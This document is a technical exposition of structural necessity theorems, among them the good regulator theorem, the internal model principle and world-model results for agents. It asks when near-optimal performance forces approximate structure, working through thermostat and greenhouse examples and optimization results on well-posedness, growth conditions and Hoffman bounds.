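# Structural necessity theorems for nearly optimal systems: what survives of the good regulator theorem, the internal model principle and world-model bounds

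## What do structural necessity theorems say, and what would a tolerant version be?

A structural necessity theorem has the form "any system that performs this well must have this structure". The system might be a thermostat, a living cell or a computer program that pursues goals, and the structure is most often some kind of model of what the system has to deal with. These theorems matter to engineers because they narrow the range of designs worth trying, and to people who study brains and AI systems because performance is usually much easier to observe than internal structure.

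Three families of results are central. A regulator is a device that chooses actions to keep some outcome steady despite disturbances, and the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, is that the simplest of the best possible regulators acts as a function of the state of the system it regulates. The internal model principle, which Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, sets out in elementary terms, is that a controller which tracks a signal perfectly by feedback contains a copy of the dynamics that generate the signal. In the most recent family, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the behaviour of an agent competent at many-step goals determines a world model, meaning an estimate of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state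 to the next. (Other writers use "world model" far more loosely, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.)

All three infer structure from performance. The opposite direction is older and easier. Control theorists have long known that an optimal controller can work from a model of its surroundings, but as Nayebi observes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), this does not mean it must. Much recent work is called "selection theorems", a term that *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) uses for results about the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine-learning training or economic competition will favour. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) credits Scott Garrabrant with the shortest form of the motivating question, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture.

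The classical theorems assume that performance is exactly optimal. A tolerant version assumes only that performance is near-optimal and concludes that the structure is approximately present. Only some of the exact theorems have tolerant versions, and a small example shows why.

### An exact theorem and an inexact thermostat

Suppose a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C through cold spells of varying severity, the worst of which would cool the room by 10 degrees if the heater did not respond. Once the room has settled, the largest remaining error is a tenth of a degree. The thermostat's only input is this error, the difference between 20 °C and the measured temperature.

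The internal model principle yields an exact theorem for this case. If the settled error is zero in every cold spell, the thermostat contains an integrator, a component that accumulates error without loss. Roughly, this is because once the error is zero, the thermostat receives the same input in a mild spell as in a bitter one, yet the heater has to run harder in the bitter one, so something inside the thermostat must hold the right setting. Boyd's lecture notes, *Integral action*, compare this with proportional control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the error and so stays constant when the error does. With an integrator, the correction grows for as long as any error remains. *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat*, a University of Georgia project, includes an integral term for this purpose, so that a room that stays slightly too cold gradually gets more heating.

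The exact theorem assumes that the error settles to zero, so it implies nothing about the internal structure of a system whose error settles at a tenth of a degree, or even a ten-thousandth.

Nearly every real system is in the same position. The simplest thermostats only switch the heater on and off, so the temperature keeps passing above and below its target, as the tutorial *On-off control system* describes for an oven. In better controllers the tracking error becomes small but never quite vanishes, and *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, a 2025 critique, treats zero error as an idealisation that holds only in the limit of infinite time. Conant and Ashby noted that a regulator which responds to errors must always leave some variation, since an error has to occur before the regulator can act on it. In their example, a cow's blood temperature must fall before the part of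 its brain that responds to such falls can raise it again. Richens and colleagues state that optimality is rare for agents with long and complicated tasks. Even if a thermostat were perfect, a thermometer that reads to a hundredth of a degree could not distinguish an error of zero from an error of a thousandth, so its readings could not establish that the exact theorem applied.

Rounding small errors down to zero and then applying the exact theorem can fail. *Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* expresses doubt that this works for every system, because the neglected errors could compound in a chaotic one. Rounding also fails for the thermostat, which is not chaotic. Suppose a proportional controller has gain k, meaning that the heater eventually warms the room by k degrees for each degree of error. A cold spell that would have cooled the room by 10 degrees then leaves a settled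 error of 10/(1 + k) degrees. With a gain of 99, the error is a tenth of a degree, even though the controller has no integrator or any other memory.

### Measuring performance and measuring structure

A tolerant theorem needs two measurements, one of how well the system does and one of how much of the structure it has.

The performance gap, ε, is how far a system falls short of the best achievable performance on a stated measure. For the thermostat, the best achievable settled error is zero, so ε is 0.1 °C. The gap depends on the measure chosen. The same thermostat may let the room drop by two degrees in the hour after a cold front arrives, so its gap would be quite different if the measure were the largest momentary error.

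For agents, the usual term is regret. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has seen, and its goal, to actions. A thermostat's policy, for example, maps the errors so far to a heater setting. Regret is how much worse the agent's policy does than the best one. Nayebi uses a normalized form, 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's chance of success and V* is the best possible chance. If the best policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the agent's policy 76 per cent, the regret is four percentage points and the normalized regret is 0.05. Richens and colleagues cap the same fraction at δ, which they call the failure rate, so that for every goal in a given class, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

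The structural error, η, is how far the system's structure is from the one in the exact theorem's conclusion. It too needs a stated measure, and a suitable one is often hard to find. For the thermostat, a natural candidate is the leak rate of a leaky integrator, a component whose accumulated value decays. The leak rate is zero for a true integrator, 0.01 per hour for one that loses about a hundredth of its stored value each hour, and infinite for a device that retains nothing.

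All the controllers with a gap of at most ε make up the ε-optimal set. Four very different thermostats belong to it when ε is a tenth of a degree:

| What is inside | Settled error in the worst cold spell | Accumulates error? |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional controller with a gain of 99 | 0.1 °C | No |
| Proportional controller with a gain of 9, plus an accumulator that leaks | 0.1 °C | Yes, with loss |
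| Proportional controller plus a true integrator | 0 °C | Yes, without loss |
| List of 50 heater settings, selected by an outdoor thermometer | up to 0.1 °C | No |

The list of settings is a slightly unfair example because it uses an outdoor reading and no feedback from the room, while the exact theorem above covers thermostats whose only input is the error. The example still shows how much the theorem depends on such side conditions.

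### Behaviour, recoverable information and internal parts

Necessity theorems reach three kinds of conclusion, and discussions of them often slide from one to another.

Some conclusions concern only behaviour. Once things have settled, any thermostat that holds the room to within a tenth of a degree must replace the heat lost to the weather, with an error worth at most a tenth of a degree of warming. All four designs in the table do this. The good regulator theorem also concerns only behaviour, despite its title. Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that an optimal regulator without needless randomness gives the same outputs for the same inputs as one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on the result. This does not mean that the regulator goes through those steps.

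Other conclusions concern recoverable information, meaning what an outsider could compute from the behaviour. A visitor with no outdoor thermometer could use the heater's log to calculate how severe each cold spell was, to within a tenth of a degree, if they knew how much warming each unit of power produces. This would work even if no part of the thermostat measured the weather. Richens and colleagues proved a similar result for agents. Their procedure gives an agent either-or goals and reconstructs the transition probabilities of its environment from the choices it makes. They note that this shows a world model is encoded in the policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the procedure to agents that act partly at random, though the estimate an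 outsider recovers from them is poorer.

Most people want conclusions about a system's internal parts, but behaviour alone cannot establish them. *Behavior versus structure*, a wiki page on agent foundations, gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, two algorithms that return the same sorted list by different steps. Thermostats can differ in the same way. One might keep a running total of the error, while another stores every reading since installation and adds them all up again each minute. Their policies are identical, and whether the second contains an integrator depends on whether a sum that exists for a moment each minute counts as a part.

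For this reason a theorem about parts needs some premise about how the system is built. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* points out that in any finite environment a long enough lookup table, which lists an action for each situation, comes as close to optimal as one likes, so a bound on performance alone cannot force more structure than a table has. The paper therefore assumes that policies run on finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) and studies how performance grows as the environment does. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem assumes instead that the regulator stores as little information as it can. If information arrives in two stages, and the second stage can pose a rich enough variety of problems, then the least that an optimal regulator can store from the first stage is its full set of probabilities for the state of the system.

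Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, treat the model as an interpretation that an observer places on the system, so they don't need to identify any part of the system as the model. They also don't require optimality, because they count a regulator as good if it keeps things within an acceptable set. In their thermostat example, the temperature has to stay between 19 and 25 °C, but the theorem would apply equally to a narrower band. It therefore covers imperfect thermostats without modification, since an observer can always attribute to such a device beliefs about its environment that update consistently. However, the theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept that a model of this kind may be trivial.

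### The tolerant form and the ways it can fail

Write V(x) for the performance of a system x, V* for the best achievable performance, and η(x) for the structural error of x. An exact theorem has the form

if V* − V(x) = 0, then η(x) = 0.

A tolerant version has the form

if V* − V(x) ≤ ε, then η(x) ≤ g(ε), where g(ε) tends to zero as ε does.

The function g is the degradation rate. It may depend on the task, for instance on how severe the cold spells are, but it must be the same for every system the theorem covers. Otherwise one would have to examine a system's interior before applying the theorem to it. A tolerant version with g(0) = 0 contains the exact theorem as a special case. By contraposition, a tolerant version also gives a minimum performance loss for missing structure, since a system whose structural error exceeds g(ε) must fall short of the optimum by more than ε.

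A tolerant theorem holds for the thermostat under one extra assumption, that the controller's gains are limited. The theorem covers designs that combine a proportional controller with a single accumulator, possibly leaky. Suppose the proportional gain is at most 9, and each degree of error, kept up for an hour, adds at most one degree of eventual warming through the accumulator. If the settled error is at most ε degrees, with ε below 1, then the leak rate is at most ε/(10(1 − ε)) per hour, which is about a tenth of ε when ε is small. For an error of at most a tenth of a degree, the leak rate can be at most 1/90 per hour, so the stored value takes about 90 hours or more to fall to a third. Good performance therefore tells us something about the controller's interior, but only if we already know the limits on the gains.

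If the proportional gain has no upper limit, g no longer tends to zero. With no accumulator, a gain of 999 reduces the settled error to a hundredth of a degree, and a gain of 9,999 reduces it to a thousandth. The exact theorem remains true, because no finite gain brings the error to zero, but the structure it guarantees at ε = 0 can be absent at every ε above zero.

A tolerant version can also be true but too loose to be useful. If the limit on the proportional gain is raised from 9 to 200, the bound on the leak still tends to zero as ε does, so the theorem has the right form. But a proportional controller with a gain of 200 holds the room to within a twentieth of a degree on its own, so the theorem restricts the leak only when the measured error is smaller than that. It is therefore useless for a thermostat accurate to a tenth of a degree. Bounds on probabilities have a similar threshold.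 Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 on an estimate's error is uninformative.

Finally, the structure may be all-or-nothing. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* concludes that certain automata contain at least two distinct loops, a property that has no degrees. Containing an integrator is also a yes-or-no property until someone decides how to grade it, and the leak rate is not the only choice. Boyd describes integral action as the extreme case in which the controller's gain for a constant error is infinite, which suggests using the reciprocal of that gain as the structural error. On this measure, the memoryless controller with a gain of 99 has a structural error of 1/99 and counts as very nearly an integrator. A tolerant theorem then holds with no limit on the gains, at a rate of ε/(10 − ε), because the measure is little more than the settled error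 in other units. The leak rate describes the controller's internals, which an engineer could inspect, and a theorem about it needs the extra assumption.

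## When do nearly optimal solutions resemble the optimal one?

Optimization theorists have studied this question since the 1950s. Numerical methods rarely reach a minimum exactly, so their users need to know whether a solution with a nearly minimal value is close to an optimal one. The resulting theory of ε-optimal sets explains why some theorems about optimal solutions extend to nearly optimal ones and others do not.

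Optimizers usually minimize a loss f instead of maximizing a performance V, so the performance gap of a candidate x is f(x) minus the smallest value of f. The simplest structural error is the distance from x to the best solution, x*. If another structural quantity is zero at x* and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then multiplying any bound on the distance by L gives a bound on that quantity.

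### Well-posed problems

In the early 1960s Tykhonov (also spelled Tikhonov) identified the minimization problems in which nearly optimal solutions must be close to the optimal one. A problem is Tykhonov well-posed if it has exactly one minimizer and every sequence of candidates whose values approach the minimum converges to that minimizer.

This has two equivalent descriptions that are closer to the tolerant form. Chen, Hoang and Long (2023), in *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems*, prove both in a more general setting, where distances count only along chosen directions. The Furi–Vignoli criterion is that the diameter of the ε-optimal set shrinks to zero as ε does. It requires f to be bounded below and lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means that the value at a limit point is never higher than any limit of the values leading up to it.

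The other description uses a forcing function, a function c of distance with c(0) = 0 that can approach zero only if the distance does. The problem is well-posed exactly when some forcing function satisfies

f(x) ≥ f(x*) + c(distance from x to x*) for every x.

To prove this for a well-posed problem, let c(t) be the greatest lower bound of the gaps among candidates at distance t from x*. If c(t) tends to zero along some sequence of distances, then there are candidates at those distances whose gaps also tend to zero. Because the problem is well-posed, these candidates converge to x*, so the distances tend to zero as required. Conversely, if the gaps of a sequence of candidates tend to zero, then so does c at their distances from x*, and therefore so do the distances.

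When the structural error is the distance from a unique optimum, well-posedness is therefore equivalent to having a tolerant version. The degradation rate at ε is the largest distance at which the forcing function c is still at most ε. Attouch and Wets (1988), in *Quantitative Stability of Variational Systems*, recommend using the largest forcing function available, because it gives the sharpest bounds. They warn that this function can be hard to construct for a large problem, mainly because nobody knows in advance where the minimizer is.

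### How growth near the optimum sets the rate

A growth condition is a forcing function with an explicit formula. For example, a problem with a single real parameter x could have its optimum at x = 0, with a loss of zero there.

If the loss is at least c|x| for some constant c, a gap of at most ε gives c|x| ≤ ε, so x lies within ε/c of the optimum. If the loss is at least (μ/2)x², where μ measures the curvature, the same step gives a distance of at most √(2ε/μ). If it is at least x⁴, the distance is at most the fourth root of ε.

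| Growth of the loss | Distance allowed by ε = 0.01 | Distance allowed by ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, c = 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Quadratic, μ = 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic, μ = 0.02 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fourth power | 0.32 | 0.1 |

These bounds are exact when the loss equals the stated function. Reducing the distance by a factor of 10 requires reducing the gap by a factor of 10 under linear growth, 100 under quadratic growth and 10,000 under fourth-power growth.

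Linear growth is the best case, but a smooth loss cannot grow linearly from a minimum in the interior of the allowed range, because the slope there is zero. *New Computational Guarantees for Solving Convex Optimization Problems with First Order Methods* (2015) makes this point for differentiable convex functions. For such problems the square root is usually the best possible rate, which makes performance rather weak evidence about structure. With μ = 2, a structural error of 0.1 worsens performance by only 0.01. The thermostat theorem had a linear rate because a leak rate cannot be negative, so the optimum is at the edge of the allowed range, where the slope need not be zero. The settled error rises by about 10 degrees per unit of leak.

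With several parameters, how closely a nearly optimal solution must resemble the optimal one depends on which parameter the structure involves. Suppose the loss is 100x² + 0.0001y². If a system's loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, x must be within 0.01 of its optimal value, but y can be off by as much as 10. A theorem about x would therefore be informative for this system, while a theorem about y would give almost no information.

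A bound on the distance from ε-optimal solutions to the optimum that shrinks to zero with ε is equivalent to a growth condition. For example, if every ε-optimal solution lies within K√ε of the optimum, then setting ε equal to a candidate's own optimality gap shows that the gap is at least (distance/K)², which is quadratic growth. Domínguez Corella and Lê (2024) reach a similar conclusion about perturbed problems in *On the growth of nonconvex functionals at strict local minimizers*, where bounds that are a power of the perturbation again require polynomial growth.

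Some growth condition holds near the minimizers of most functions that people write down. *On growth error bound conditions with an application to heavy ball method* (2023) proves this for every function definable in an o-minimal structure, a broad class that includes polynomials and excludes functions that oscillate endlessly. But the growth can be extremely slow. The function exp(−1/x²), set to zero at x = 0, is so flat near its minimum that a point whose value is within one millionth of the minimum can still be about 0.27 from the minimizer.

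### A unique optimum with good solutions far away

The loss x²/(1 + x⁴) has only one minimizer, x = 0, where its value is zero. It rises to one half at x = 1 and x = −1, then falls back towards zero as x moves further out on either side. At x = 1,000 it is about a millionth. So for every positive ε, there are ε-optimal solutions arbitrarily far from the optimum, and the theorem that zero loss implies x = 0 does not extend to losses that are only close to zero.

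Near its minimum at zero, this loss is almost indistinguishable from x², so nearby ε-optimal points lie within about √ε of the minimum. But points far from zero are also ε-optimal. For ε = 0.01, the ε-optimal set consists of the points within about 0.1 of zero and all points farther than about 10 from it. As ε shrinks, the outer part recedes to a distance of about 1/√ε but never disappears.

Chen and colleagues use x²e^(−x), which fails in the same way on one side, to show how this can mislead a numerical search. Newton's method, started at x = 0.6, jumps to x = 21.6 on its first step. The loss there is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and it keeps falling as the iterates move further from the minimizer at zero, so anyone who watched only the loss would conclude that the search was succeeding. They note that the method does converge to the minimizer from any starting point at or below one half.

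Outside knowledge about where x lies can fix such a problem. *Moduli of regularity and rates of convergence for Fejér monotone sequences* (2017) distinguishes a single growth function that works everywhere from separate growth functions for each bounded region. The loss x²/(1 + x⁴) has only the second kind. An engineer who already knew that |x| was at most 9 could conclude from a gap of 0.01 that x is within about 0.1 of zero.

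### The compactness argument

This restriction on the candidates works quite generally. A set of candidates is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. When finitely many real numbers describe each candidate, this means that the set is bounded (those numbers all lie within some fixed range) and closed (the set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members).

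Suppose the candidate set is compact, performance V and structural error η are continuous on it, and an exact theorem holds, meaning that a gap of zero implies η = 0. Then a tolerant version also holds. For every τ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that every candidate with a gap of at most ε has structural error below τ.

To prove this, fix τ and consider the candidates whose structural error is at least τ. If there are none, any positive ε works. Otherwise, they form a closed subset of a compact set because η is continuous, so they are themselves a compact set. The gap is also continuous, so it attains a minimum m on this set. If m were zero, the exact theorem would give the candidate attaining it a structural error of zero, but its error is at least τ. So m is positive, and for any positive ε below m, every candidate with a gap of at most ε has a structural error below τ.

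The argument requires neither a unique optimum nor a convex loss (one where no chord between two points of the graph dips below the graph). It turns every exact necessity theorem that meets its conditions into a tolerant one, but it gives no rate at which nearly optimal solutions approach optimal ones as the gap shrinks. For example, it applies to the loss x¹⁰⁰ on the interval from −1 to 1. There, x tends to zero as the gap does, but a gap of 0.01 still allows x to be as large as 0.955.

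The argument also treats one task at a time. Consider the losses (μ/2)x² on the same interval, with 0 < μ ≤ 2. A tolerant theorem holds for each loss, but no single rate covers them all, because the bound for any fixed ε becomes useless once μ is small enough. If μ must be at least 0.5, for example, a common rate exists. More generally, the same proof gives a common rate when applied to pairs of task and candidate, provided that the tasks also form a compact set, that the performance gap and structural error vary continuously with both task and candidate, and that the exact theorem holds for every task.

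### How the argument breaks down

An unbounded candidate set is the most familiar obstacle, and the proportional thermostat with no limit on its gain is an example from control theory. A bounded set can fail as well, if each candidate has infinitely many parameters. Chen and colleagues give the loss

f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂|/2 + |x₃|/3 + …,

where the candidates are infinite lists of numbers whose absolute values have a finite sum, and that sum measures distance. The loss is convex and continuous, and its only minimizer is the list of zeros. But the list with a 1 in position n and zeros elsewhere is always at distance 1 from the minimizer, and its loss is only 1/n.

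If the lists have a fixed length N, a tolerant theorem holds again with a linear rate, because the distance is at most N times the gap. But when N = 1,000 and the gap is 0.01, the bound allows a distance of 10. The theorem fails only in infinite dimensions, but the bound can become useless when N is finite but large.

The other common obstacle is a discontinuous structural property. Suppose the structural error of a thermostat is 0 if it contains an exact integrator and 1 if it does not. With both gains at the limits in the thermostat theorem, a leak rate of 0.001 per hour leaves a worst settled error of about 0.01 degrees, and a leak rate of 0.000001 per hour leaves about 0.00001 degrees. The structural error is 1 in both cases and drops to 0 only when the leak rate is exactly 0. The proof then fails because it requires the candidates with a large structural error to form a closed set.

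The same trouble can arise when counting memory states. A device that must store a number between 0 and 1 and report it later needs infinitely many states to report every number exactly. With 50 states, it can divide the range into 50 equal intervals and report the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than 0.01. Adding states shrinks the error further, so a device can come as close as one likes to perfect performance with finitely many. Grading the property, by letting the required number of states depend on the allowed error ε, restores a tolerant theorem. Each state yields one report, which is within ε of the truth for a range of numbers at most 2ε wide, so a device that is never wrong by more than ε needs at least 1/(2ε) states.

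Nearly optimal solutions sometimes must share an all-or-nothing property of the optimal one. Suppose a device has to store one of three equally likely signals. With only two states it can be right at most two times in three, so any device that is right more often than that has at least three states. This threshold exists because every device without that property loses at least a fixed amount of performance. The loss can be small, though. If one of the signals occurs only once in a thousand trials, a two-state device that stores only the other two is still right 99.9 per cent of the time.

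### Linear programs and sharp minima

The strongest general results concern linear programs, which minimize a linear loss subject to finitely many linear inequalities. Hoffman (1952), in *On Approximate Solutions of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, proved the theorem behind them. Let Ax ≤ b be a finite system of linear inequalities that has at least one solution. Then there is a constant H such that every point x, however far away, satisfies

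distance from x to the nearest solution ≤ H × (size of the violations at x),

where an inequality that x satisfies counts as a violation of zero.

This applies to a linear program once the inequality "the loss is at most its minimum value" is added to the constraints. The solutions of the enlarged system are exactly the optimal solutions of the program. A permitted candidate with a gap of ε satisfies all the original inequalities and violates the new one by ε, so it lies within a constant times ε of an optimal solution. The bound requires only linearity and the existence of an optimal solution, so the candidate set can be unbounded.

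Hoffman pointed out that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, a method that brings the violations to zero also brings a player's strategy close to the set of optimal strategies. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and one of them wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar otherwise. The best strategy is to show heads half the time. A player who shows heads with probability p can lose an average of |2p − 1| dollars per round to an opponent who exploits the bias, so a player whose worst-case average loss is at most one cent must have p within 0.005 of one half. This is a tolerant structural necessity theorem, although the structure is only a probability in the player's behaviour.

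The constant can be large. Suppose a program minimizes the height y subject to y ≥ 0.001x and y ≥ −0.001x. The permitted points lie on or above a very shallow V with its lowest point at x = 0, so a solution with a gap of 0.01 can be 10 units away in x. The constant is also hard to calculate. Hoffman wrote that each of his estimates "requires an inordinate amount of computation except in special cases". *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) reports that the exact value is typically still hard to compute, though good upper bounds exist for systems of equations.

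Hoffman's bound is better than the compactness argument in one respect, because the same constant works for every right-hand side b for which the system has a solution, as *Equivalence and invariance of the chi and Hoffman constants of a matrix* (2019) makes explicit. If b represents available resources, for example, one rate covers every feasible level of resources.

*Weak Sharp Minima in Mathematical Programming* (Burke and Ferris, 1993) studies the same linear growth for more general losses. The optimal solutions form a set of weak sharp minima if, for some α > 0, the gap of every permitted x is at least α times its distance to the nearest optimal solution. An x with gap ε is then at most ε/α from an optimal solution. The word "weak" means that there may be several optimal solutions. This matters for necessity theorems because very different systems may all be optimal and still share the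 structure in question.

Burke and Ferris reproduce a result of Mangasarian and Meyer that the solutions of a linear program always have this property. They show that the solutions of a convex quadratic program have it only if the loss has no curvature in any permitted direction in which it is flat to first order. If there is curvature in such a direction, the loss grows only quadratically along it, and the rate falls back to a square root.

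### When the problem itself is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the loss function is known exactly. In practice it is an estimate, and an exact theorem about the estimated problem may not hold for the real one. Hadamard well-posedness requires the optimal solution to vary continuously with the problem's data. *Well-Posed Optimization Problems* (Dontchev and Zolezzi, 1993) gives a unified treatment of Hadamard and Tykhonov well-posedness and the links between them, with applications including optimal control.

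Every nearly optimal solution is an optimal solution of a problem with a slightly different loss. If f(x) is within ε of the minimum of the loss f, then raising every value of f below f(x) to f(x) changes the loss by at most ε anywhere and makes x an exact minimizer. So if small changes to the loss can only move its minimizers slightly, nearly optimal solutions must lie close to the optimum.

Attouch and Wets measure how different two problems are by comparing the regions on and above the graphs of their losses. Within a ball of chosen size, the distance between the problems is at most h if every point of either region lies within h of the other region. They assume that one loss has a forcing function at its minimizer and that the other loss is close enough to the first, but neither has to be convex. If the first loss grows like the p-th power of the distance from its minimizer, the minimizer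 moves by at most a constant times the p-th root of h. For the loss x² and h = 0.01, their inequality limits the movement to at most 0.2.

They also show by example that the exponent cannot be improved. The losses x²/2 + 0.1|x| and x²/2 + 0.1|x − 0.1| never differ by more than 0.01, but the first is smallest at 0 and the second at 0.1.

Another of their examples shows that the set of near-optimal solutions can be stable when the exact optimum is not. The problem is to find the point nearest the origin on the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), using taxicab distance, which is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. Every point on the segment is at distance 1, so all of them are optimal. If the second endpoint moves to (1.001, 0), the only optimal point is (0, 1), although the far end is worse by just 0.001. An exact theorem about the second problem would establish that the solution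 is (0, 1), but that depends on a difference too small to matter in most applications. The set of solutions within 0.01 of the best hardly changes, because it includes the whole segment before and after the move.

This stability holds for convex problems in general. The third part of the series, *Quantitative stability of variational systems* (1993), proves that the ε-optimal set moves by at most a constant times the change in the problem. *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) uses a version with the explicit constant 1 + 4r/ε. This version assumes convex, lower semicontinuous losses on a finite-dimensional space, with minimizers less than r from the origin and minimum values above −r. With r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the constant is 401, so a change of 0.0001 in the problem moves the set by at most about 0.04. The constant grows without limit as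 ε tends to zero, as it must if exact optima can jump. Such a bound does not limit the size of the set, so a very stable set can still contain points that have almost nothing in common, as in the taxicab example.

In *Stability and Error Analysis for Optimization and Generalized Equations*, Royset (2019) avoids assuming convexity by allowing a larger optimality gap. If two problems are at distance h, every ε-optimal solution of one lies within h of a δ-optimal solution of the other, for any δ > ε + 2h. The comparison must cover a region large enough to contain the minimum values and near-optimal solutions of both problems.

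Royset's result extends a tolerant theorem about the true loss to systems scored with a slightly inaccurate loss. Suppose the true loss is x², the measured loss is at distance 0.001 from it, and a system comes within 0.01 of the best measured score. Then its x must be within about 0.11 of zero, compared with 0.1 if the measurement were perfect.

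## Does the good regulator theorem hold for a nearly optimal regulator?

If the system has finitely many states and the regulator has finitely many actions, a version of the good regulator theorem must hold for nearly optimal regulators. The compactness argument applies because the regulator's choice probabilities form a compact set and its performance varies continuously with them. But the exact theorem and any such version of it establish much less than the theorem's title suggests.

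### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby describe regulation with four variables. A disturbance D affects the state S of a system, the regulator takes an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the bird's angle of flight, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and a good outcome is a hit.

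They consider judging a regulator by whether the outcome always falls in a set of good outcomes, or by the size of its root-mean-square error, but settle on entropy. One advantage is that entropy also applies to outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish caught in a trawl. In bits, it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

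The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a deterministic function of the system's state. To prove it, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. Moving a little probability from whichever outcome is less common overall to the other would make the distribution more uneven and so lower its entropy. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can therefore drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator does so in every state.

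Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. They accept that some equally successful regulators are not functions of the state, for example because they toss a coin between two equivalent actions. They regard these regulators as unnecessarily complex. Virgo and colleagues point out that the word "every" in their paper's title is therefore too strong.

### Constant regulators and bad outcomes

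In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that the proof gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model of an arbitrarily complicated system. The function from the system's state to the regulator's output can even be constant, in which case the regulator ignores the system.

Suppose a greenhouse regulator has two options each day. It can shut the vents and leave the glass unshaded, so the temperature depends only on the sun, or open the vents and draw the shades, so the temperature depends only on the wind.

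| Kind of day | Share of days | Vents shut, no shade | Vents open, shaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny and calm | 50.0% | 40 °C | 21 °C |
| Sunny and windy | 20.1% | 40 °C | 19 °C |
| Cloudy and calm | 20.0% | 15 °C | 21 °C |
| Cloudy and windy | 9.9% | 15 °C | 19 °C |

If the vents are shut every day, the temperature is 40 °C on 70.1 per cent of days and 15 °C on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.880 bits. If they are open every day, the temperature is 21 °C on 70.0 per cent of days and 19 °C on the rest, which gives 0.881 bits. Any rule that varies with the weather produces at least three different temperatures and an entropy of at least 1.15 bits. The optimal regulator therefore shuts the vents every day, which satisfies the theorem even though its "model" of the weather is a constant.

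It also overheats the plants on most days. Entropy depends on how often each temperature occurs, not on what the temperatures are, so this regulator scores better than one that keeps the greenhouse within a degree of 20 °C. A commenter on Harwood's (2025) post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* likewise objects that minimizing entropy narrows the spread of outcomes without determining their centre. Harwood replies that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat that spread temperatures evenly between −25 and 75 °C would average the target of 25 °C, but one that kept them in a narrower range around the target would be better.

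The commenter adds that a room thermostat regulates by feedback and models nothing, and that the theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem's setup has no time and no feedback from the outcome. Harwood accepts that the setup is a toy model, of interest for studying agents but probably useless for control engineering. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) similarly questions the theorem's relevance to neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

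### A tolerant version and its rate

A tolerant version with an explicit rate follows from the concavity of entropy, which means that the entropy of a mixture of distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies. A regulator that acts partly at random behaves as if, on each occasion, it drew a deterministic map from states to actions and followed it. If it draws map h with probability w(h), and always following h would give an entropy of H(h), then

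H(Z) ≥ Σ w(h) H(h).

Let H* be the lowest entropy that any map achieves. By the inequality above, no random regulator can do better. Let g be the difference between H* and the entropy of the best map that is not optimal, and let W be the total weight on maps that are not optimal. Each of those maps has an entropy of at least H* + g, so

H(Z) ≥ H* + gW.

If the regulator's entropy exceeds the minimum by at most ε, it follows that

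W ≤ ε/g.

When only one map is optimal, the regulator must take that map's action with probability at least 1 − ε/g in every state. The bound on the probability of any other action is linear in ε, as it is for linear programs, and here too the optimum is at a corner of the set of candidates.

The bound is most useful when the regulator can hold the outcome constant, so that H* = 0. Suppose there are ten equally likely states and only one outcome the regulator can produce in all of them. Any map that is not optimal produces a different outcome in at least one state, so the outcome entropy is at least 0.469 bits. A performance gap of 0.01 bits therefore limits W to about 2.1 per cent.

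A direct calculation gives a stronger result. If the outcome departs from its usual value with probability q, the entropy is at least −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which reaches 0.01 bits when q is about 0.00086. With 0.01 bits of excess entropy, the outcome can therefore depart from its usual value at most about 0.09 per cent of the time, however many states there are. With ten equally likely states, this reduces the limit on W to about 0.9 per cent. The general bound is looser because it does not account for how steeply entropy rises as an outcome's probability increases from zero.

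Even this stronger limit barely constrains what a regulator does in rare states. A regulator that always fails in a state that occurs once in 10,000 occasions, and never fails otherwise, has an entropy of only 0.0015 bits. A performance gap of 0.01 bits therefore does not restrict what the regulator does in that state.

### When a very different map is almost as good

In the greenhouse, g is 0.0012 bits. For any performance gap larger than that, ε/g exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative. No proof could give an informative bound for such gaps, because opening the vents every day is within 0.0012 bits of optimal but differs from the optimal action every day.

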